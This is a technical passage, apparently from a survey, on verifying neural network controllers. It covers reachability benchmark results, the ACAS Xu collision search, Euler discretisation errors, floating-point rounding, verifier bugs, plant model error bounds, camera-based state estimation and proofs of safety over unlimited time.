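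An instance counts as "solved" if the tool proves a specification that holds, or if it finishes computing a reachable set when the specification does not hold. In the second case the tool need not show a violation, so "handled" is a better word than "solved".

| Instance | Specification | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | holds | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s | failed |
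| TORA, stay in the box | holds | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s | failed |
| 500-neuron car | holds | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | failed | failed |
| Rigid body | holds | 3.5 s | failed | 20.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | holds | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | failed | failed |
| Navigation, set-based training | holds | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | failed | failed |
| Quadrotor | presumed to hold | failed | failed | failed | failed |
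| Docking | presumed to hold | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| TORA, reach the goal (sigmoid) | does not hold | 0.3 s | 17.3 s | 12.7 s | 0.8 s |
| TORA, reach the goal (tanh) | does not hold | 0.1 s | 1.4 s | 8.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Single pendulum | does not hold | 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 3.8 s | 1.1 s |
| Airplane | does not hold | 14.6 s | failed | 61.1 s | failed |

CLIPPER handles 10 of the 12 instances and CORA handles eight. If we count only proofs, CLIPPER has six and CORA has five. CLIPPER's extra proof is for the rigid body, though CORA proves the competition's continuous-time version of it in 5.2 seconds.

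CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that Akinwande and colleagues count as true. They count the quadrotor and docking specifications as true because they simulated a sample of trajectories and found no violation. No tool in the comparison proved either specification in discrete time.

The remaining two tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, encode the whole loop as an optimisation problem with on/off variables. They support only four of the instances, mainly because they require ReLU controllers. For the 500-neuron car they took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds, compared with CLIPPER's 79. CLIPPER has a much clearer advantage over these two tools, which are the most similar to it, than over CORA. CORA was faster on the car and both navigation controllers, and it computed the smallest final set on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues think the difference in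 set size arises because CLIPPER stores each reachable set as a box, which causes wrapping when the set rotates as the vehicle turns.

Some of the failures may come from how Akinwande and colleagues adapted the tools. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so they replaced its plant calculation and switched off its search for violations. The modified tool failed on cruise control, the TORA box and the car, although the original had proved the continuous-time versions in at most 11 seconds each. They also ran CORA on cruise control at a lower precision than its developers use, because the higher setting made it crash. They checked their other settings against those each team had used in the competition.

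### Collisions in an aircraft collision avoidance system

Most of these benchmarks start from a small set of states. For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for all the speeds and directions its networks were designed to handle. The aircraft may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder may fly at 0 to 1,200 feet per second and approach from any direction. An encounter begins when the two are just over 60,760 feet apart, where the system becomes active.

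The system has 45 networks, each with 6 layers of 50 neurons. It chooses one each second according to the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine options). The backward search from the collision states has four steps:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells according to the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, compute the exact set of states one second earlier.
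3. Round those states to a grid, run the networks at the grid points, and keep only the states for which a network issues that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

The second step is exact because an aircraft turning at a constant rate has linear equations of motion. The rounding in the third step means the method only has to run the networks at finitely many points. It doesn't have to bound their outputs over a set, so it works for networks of any size or type.

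If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, the system with rounded inputs can collide from an allowed starting state. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process always ends, either with a real collision or with a proof that the rounded system is safe. In the second case the original system could still be unsafe.

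The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gives 1,267,200 cells. The collisions it found also occurred when replayed in the original system. Many of them involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In one, the system turns an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second back into the path of an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second.

Bak and Tran then proved the rounded system safe for a faster aircraft, at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. But they found a collision at 964 feet per second. The system keeps advising right turns, and the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude, which is inside the 500-foot limit.

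The collisions appear only when the speeds can vary, so fixing the speeds can hide them. An earlier study had proved a simpler horizontal system safe for an aircraft at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185, using 227 hours of processor time. With the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger system safe in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

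They also tested how well random simulation finds these collisions. They drew starting states uniformly from the whole operating range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each, once for aircraft at the same altitude and once for aircraft that reach the same altitude later:

| | Same altitude throughout | Same altitude reached later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
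| Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At the same altitude, about one simulation in 88,000 ends in a collision. A tester who ran 13,809 simulations, enough to bound the collision probability at 0.1% with 99.9999% confidence, would have an 85% chance of seeing no collisions. In the second case, even a full batch of 1.5 million simulations would contain no collision about 93% of the time. The simulations also missed whole types of encounter. The slowest intruder in any simulated collision at the same altitude flew at 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.

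Developers had originally tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic flight patterns and sensor errors, and found a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. That figure helps compare the risk with and without the system, but it doesn't show whether a given collision is due to the sensors or to the advice. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and pilots who obey instantly, so sensor errors and slow pilots can't explain the collisions they found. The same assumptions weaken their safety proof for fast aircraft, which doesn't cover a slow pilot or an intruder that turns. They also analyzed networks based on an early prototype, so their results don't show that the finished system has the same faults.

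Later work has tried to build safety into the system. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) study simplified horizontal and vertical versions. Networks are used to save memory, since even a heavily reduced version of the horizontal table takes more than 2 GB and a current flight computer has 512 MB. They run the network on every entry of the table and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks this list of corrections first and uses the network only if the list has no entry for the current state. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons reproduce at least 97% of the table, so the list stays fairly short. Together, the network and list are almost a thousand times smaller than the original table in the horizontal version and more than ten times smaller in the vertical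 one.

This guarantees agreement with the table at every grid point, but proving that following the table prevents collisions still requires a closed-loop analysis. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) addresses that question for the vertical system. It takes a set of actions already proven safe for unlimited time and checks whether the network always chooses from that set. The check therefore doesn't have to follow the aircraft's motion step by step, and the result isn't limited to a fixed time horizon.

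### What limits current tools

Systems with many state variables and large starting sets are hard to verify. The quadrotor is the only competition system with 12 state variables that any tool has proved safe, and six of those variables start at exactly zero. The airplane also has 12, but a single trajectory is enough to show that it violates its requirement. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's discrete-time failures on the airplane and the rigid body to computational demands that grow with the number of state variables and the size of the network. The size of the starting set also matters. Docking has only four variables and remains unproved, but each position coordinate can start anywhere in a range of width 36. The rigid body has six variables, each with a starting range of only 0.01.

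Frequent control steps are another obstacle. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which makes 500 rounds of analysis, while no other benchmark in the competition has more than 50. Each round can add excess to the computed set, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools fail. CORA succeeded only after reducing every starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The requirement is also very tight. A cart that starts up to 0.1 from the centre must end within 0.001 of it, so the computed set must become a hundred times narrower in that direction despite the excess from each round.

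Nonlinear requirements such as the docking rule make the check harder. In docking, CORA's reachable set also grows uncontrollably within the 40 control periods, although the simulated trajectories look stable. Since the plant is linear, most of that growth must start with the enclosure of the network, which has 512 tanh neurons, and the loop then amplifies it.

The competition doesn't include larger networks, so it provides little evidence about them. Sasaki and colleagues call for benchmarks with larger networks and more complex plants. The camera-based braking system gives some idea of the difficulty. Its controller combines an image generator with a convolutional network, and CLIPPER left most of the difficult cells undecided even after 120 hours of computation on a high-end graphics processor.

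## From the verified model to the real system

A reachability proof applies to a model, including its equations, timing, sensors and exact arithmetic. The benchmark models allow for very little difference from a physical system. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues define nearly all the disturbance sets to contain only zero. One exception is the 500-neuron car, whose acceleration can be off by 0.0001. If the units are metres and seconds, a 1% uphill slope changes a car's acceleration by about 0.1, a thousand times as much.

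### Timing and discretisation

The single pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds on. It meets this requirement when the network controller holds each action for 0.05 seconds, but not when the controller reacts continuously or when Euler steps approximate the plant's motion. For continuous feedback, Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run from the upper corner of the starting set that is still outside the safe range at 0.5 seconds.

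An Euler step updates the angle using the speed at the start of the step, so an action affects the angle one step late. Suppose the pendulum starts at its highest angle, 1.175, with its highest speed, 0.2, and has a constant acceleration of −2.3. After 0.5 seconds its true angle is 0.988, which is safe, but ten Euler steps give 1.016, which is unsafe. The pendulum's real acceleration varies, but a difference of this size can change the result when the safety margin is small.

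The effect is much larger for TORA, the cart on a spring. Two of its controllers, one with a tanh output and one with sigmoid neurons, must bring the cart's position to between −0.1 and 0.2 and its velocity to between −0.9 and −0.6 within 5 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove that both controllers do so in continuous time, while *Closing the Loop* lists both as failing with Euler steps of 0.5 seconds.

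We can check by hand that no controller could meet the requirement in this discrete model. From a typical start at position −0.76 and velocity −0.44, the spring alone would take the cart to position 0.21 and velocity −0.85 after 5 seconds, at the edge of the goal. Ten Euler steps over the same period give position 1.51 and velocity −2.21, because each step makes the swing about 12% larger. The rotating weight changes the cart's acceleration by at most 0.1. Over ten steps, this can move the Euler result by at most 0.9, but the goal is more than 1.8 away. The cart also misses the goal at every earlier step.

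The same calculation casts doubt on a positive result. *Closing the Loop* reports that five tools proved that a third TORA controller keeps all variables between −2 and 2, and gives the controller's time step as 1 second. But from position 0.65 and velocity −0.65, Euler steps of that length put the cart at 0, −1.3 and −2.6, and the rotating weight can change the last value by at most 0.3. Every other allowed starting state also leaves the safe range at the third step. Either the tools used a different step or formula from the published one, or the results are wrong.

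The safest remedy is to analyse the continuous plant with the controller's real timing, including any delay between reading the sensors and applying the action. Another remedy is to bound the discretisation error and add it to the disturbance. If M is the largest second derivative of a state variable during a step of length h, the Euler error in that step is at most Mh²/2. For M = 0.9, this is 0.11 with steps of 0.5 seconds and 0.000045 with steps of 0.01 seconds. A proof with this extra disturbance holds for the continuous plant at the sampling instants, and the reachable sets for whole time intervals cover the moments between them.

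### Publishing the exact requirement

A result is hard to interpret without its exact requirement. For the rigid body benchmark, the competition report specifies that the system must not reach a certain box of states within 3 seconds, but it also states that the aim is to show that this specification "does not hold". The result tables of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach label the task "avoid" and mark it as verified, which presumably means that the system stays out of the box.

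The text reports a proof for immrax, but the table marks a violation. A later passage lists this benchmark among those where continuous feedback can change the outcome, which fits the table better. A reader who sees only a tick or a cross cannot tell which claim it refers to. A standard file format for closed-loop benchmarks would prevent this ambiguity if it also recorded the controller's timing and the integration method.

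### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs treat a network's outputs as exact real numbers. A computer uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In double precision, it equals 1.

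In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such sums to hide switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another depended on the order of additions. On a graphics processor, it classified 0.11% of images correctly when given them one at a time and 98.11% when given them in groups of ten.

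All ten verifier configurations tested on these networks missed the switch that depends on precision and the hardest of the switches that depend on order. Exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the verifier would still have analysed the real-number network instead of the one that runs.

Szász and colleagues suggest making the deployed computation deterministic, so that it always performs the same operations in the same order. The verifier can then compute its bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules. They prove that, for sums, interval bounds computed this way contain the deployed result. If the order can vary, the bounds may miss some possible results.

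Ordinary networks are much less fragile. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a program that certifies that no image within a distance ε of a given image gets a different class. The program is formally verified and computes without rounding, but it assumes that the network doesn't round either. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary test images at the usual distances, 0.14 to 0.3, found none.

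Murray then added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point, rounding the large numbers loses small differences that decide the class. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. But for 24 of the 9,549 certified images, the search found a differently classified image within the certified distance.

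Murray computes a separate bound on how far rounding can change a network's outputs, and uses the proof assistant Rocq to check the theory behind the bound. For a controller, an engineer could treat this bound as a small disturbance to its action. This should enlarge the reachable set only slightly if the network was trained normally.

### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. These are hard to notice, because a false "safe" result can only be exposed by finding a violation. To help detect such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 known violations that standard search methods fail to find. A verifier that reports any of these cases as safe must have a bug.

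The test exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two had the same bug because both use the auto_LiRPA library, which handled one kind of pooling layer incorrectly until its developers fixed it. Agreement between two tools is therefore weaker evidence when they share code. CROWN-Reach and CLIPPER also use auto_LiRPA, although the controllers in the closed-loop competition have no pooling layers. Kaulen and colleagues included the benchmark in the 2025 competition for networks alone.

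Passing such a test does not prove that a tool is sound. A stronger test is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs as trees. Each branch point splits a neuron into its on and off cases, and each leaf holds weights that combine the inequalities there into a contradiction.

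For the two-neuron example, a proof that the next state never reaches 1.2 needs one split:

- If x ≥ 0, the next state is 0.5x. Half of the inequality x ≤ 1 gives 0.5x ≤ 0.5, which contradicts 0.5x ≥ 1.2.
- If x ≤ 0, the next state is again 0.5x, which is at most 0 and so cannot be 1.2 or more.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and repeat the sums. Real proofs can be very large, partly because verifiers record many intermediate facts that the final proof doesn't need. Isac and colleagues removed these facts, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

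The checker must be reliable too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect it as well. Researchers wrote another checker in Imandra, a language in which they can also prove the program correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this the first certified proof checker for neural networks, and says that verifying a mature verifier directly is close to infeasible. *TorchLean* (2026) instead rebuilds the bound calculations in the proof assistant Lean and proves them sound, but it does not yet include the full search of α,β-CROWN.

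These projects cover only networks, and a checkable proof for a closed loop would also need checkable enclosures of the plant's motion. Converting a network between file formats leaves another gap. When Akinwande and colleagues converted controllers for immrax, they checked that the outputs agreed to within 0.0001. A proof about the converted network does not strictly apply to the original unless it allows for that difference.

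### Errors in the model of the plant

A proof about a learned predictor covers only the predictor's forecasts, which can be wrong, as they were for the pendulum model that treated positive and negative angles differently.

A proved bound on the prediction error solves this. Let f(x) be the true next state and m(x) the predicted one, and suppose they differ by at most e in each variable for every x in some region D. We then enlarge the set after each step:

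R̂(t+1) = m(R̂(t)) + [−e, e],

where [−e, e] stands for a box with that range in every variable. If R̂(t) contains the true state and lies inside D, then R̂(t+1) contains the next true state. The tool has to check at each step that the set is still inside D, because the bound says nothing about states elsewhere. If the predictor also takes an action as input, D must include the possible actions.

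The effect of the extra width depends on the dynamics. If each step halves the distance between states, the total enlargement never exceeds 2e. If each step increases distances by 10%, it reaches about 1,160e after 50 steps, so an error of 0.001 per step grows to more than 1.

The bound can come from several places. A network may replace equations that are known but slow to evaluate. A verifier can then bound the difference between the network and the equations directly. If there are only measurements, we also need a limit on how fast the system's response can vary. Suppose every state in D is within a distance r of a measured one, and the prediction error at the measured states is at most q, including any measurement error. If L_f and L_m are Lipschitz constants of the system and the predictor, then

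e = q + (L_f + L_m)·r.

With q = 0.01, r = 0.02, L_f = 1.5 and L_m = 1.2, this gives e = 0.064, most of which comes from the gaps between measurements. A verifier can compute L_m from the network, but L_f has to come from physical knowledge, because samples alone cannot establish its value.

Engineers can also test whether recorded runs lie inside the model's reachable set, which is known as conformance testing. If a run leaves the set, the model is wrong or its disturbance set is too small. Suppose the toy cart's model limits the disturbance to between −0.1 and 0.1, but a recording shows the cart moving from 1 to 0.37 in one step. The model allows only 0.4 to 0.6, so the disturbance range must extend down to −0.13 or lower. With a range that reaches −0.13, the cart can hit the wall as early as step 10 instead of step 13, so the earlier proof of safety for 12 steps no longer applies to the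 real cart.

Comparing each recorded step with the model is better than comparing only whole runs, because a run can stay inside a wide reachable set even though some of its steps are impossible in the model. Even if every recorded step fits, the next one might not. The error bound from conformance testing is therefore an assumption supported by evidence, and the safety proof depends on it. The sampling methods described earlier can attach a probability to that assumption.

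### Cameras and estimated states

Most of the benchmark controllers receive the exact state, but a real controller receives an estimate from sensors, which can be wrong. One way to model this is to write the estimate as the true state plus an error within fixed limits. The plant then evolves from the true state, while the controller computes its action from the estimate.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this by working backward from the failure states. For each point on a grid of states, the method computes how close to failure the system can get within the horizon under the worst-case errors and disturbances. If the result is positive, the system cannot fail from that state within the horizon. The grid calculation also has numerical error, which a strict proof would have to bound.

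One test of the method used an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The network's errors were measured on images from a flight simulator, and limits were chosen to contain a given share of them. With limits that cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors, the aircraft was safe from its starting state. With limits that cover 99.7%, the original steering formula failed, but the same formula with different coefficients was safe.

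The remaining 0.32% of errors matter because a run contains many images. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, about 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits. One such error may well be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover that run. The proof also doesn't cover weather or lighting that makes the errors larger than in the simulator.

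Lin and colleagues also studied a lunar rover that loses track of its position in the dark. The bound on its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second until the rover turns on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. For a neural controller, they used α,β-CROWN to bound the steering commands it could give across the possible estimates. They then computed how long the rover could safely drive from each state without lights.

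In a comparison with the method on another controller of the same rover, 10,000 random simulations from each grid state still missed many unsafe states, although the estimates had settled after about 1,000. Stable sampling results therefore don't show that the worst case has been found. In a separate comparison, NNV found dangerous regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large in volume as those found by the grid method. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the grid method is limited to systems with few variables.

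The other approach is to replace the camera with an image generator, as described earlier. In the emergency braking system that CLIPPER analysed, the generator receives the distance to the obstacle and four numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 that vary the image and can change at every control step. A proof covers all images the generator can produce within those limits, but a real camera may produce others, for instance in rain or glare. Engineers can test for this by checking whether the braking force for each recorded camera image lies within the range computed for that distance and speed. Like conformance testing, this check can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out.

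### Beyond the time horizon

A safety proof for the first 5 seconds doesn't cover the sixth. The computed sets often grow as the horizon is extended, and no finite number of steps covers unlimited time by itself. A proof can cover unlimited time if the computed set at one step lies entirely inside the set from an earlier step.

Suppose all states reachable at step k lie inside the starting set. The next k steps then begin from states the analysis has already covered, so they can only lead to states that were reachable in the first k steps. The same is true of every later block of k steps. If the reachable sets for the first k steps avoid the unsafe set, the system never enters it.

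In the two-neuron example, the starting set runs from −1 to 1 and the zonotope method gives a next set from −0.75 to 0.75. One step therefore proves that the state stays between −1 and 1 forever. The proof still holds with a disturbance of up to 0.25 per step. With plain boxes, the proof works only after a split at zero and without any disturbance.

The set at step k only has to lie inside the union of all earlier sets, not inside the starting set, because each earlier set leads into the next one. This also works for over-approximations if each computed set contains all successors of the one before.

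The argument has several conditions:

- The plant, the controller and the allowed disturbances must follow the same rules at all times. The rover's position error grows with time, so the time since it last used its lights has to be one of the state variables.
- The state must include everything that affects the future, such as the previous advisory in VerticalCAS. For a sampled controller, both sets must belong to the same point in the control period.
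- The later set must fit inside the earlier ones in all variables together. A plot of two variables can't show this.
- The sets in between must be safe as well, including those for the time between steps.

The learned pendulum model was back inside its starting set after 50 steps, so it must also be there at steps 100, 150 and so on. Proving that it always avoids a given region would require checking the first 49 steps too.

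Some benchmarks can't satisfy these conditions as they stand. Six of the quadrotor's variables start at exactly zero, so a later set with any width in those variables can't fit inside the starting set. We can try a larger starting set that includes the original, but the analysis then has to cover more states. In the cruise control benchmark, the cars' positions keep increasing, so the sets never return to the starting set. Using the distance between the cars instead of their positions would fix this, but the front car in the model also never stops braking, so after about 16 seconds it starts driving backwards. A proof for unlimited time would need a model in which the car stops.

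For the emergency braking system, CLIPPER follows the car until its highest possible speed has fallen to zero and checks that it has kept clear of the obstacle up to then. No later step needs checking, because the obstacle doesn't move and a stopped car stays where it is.
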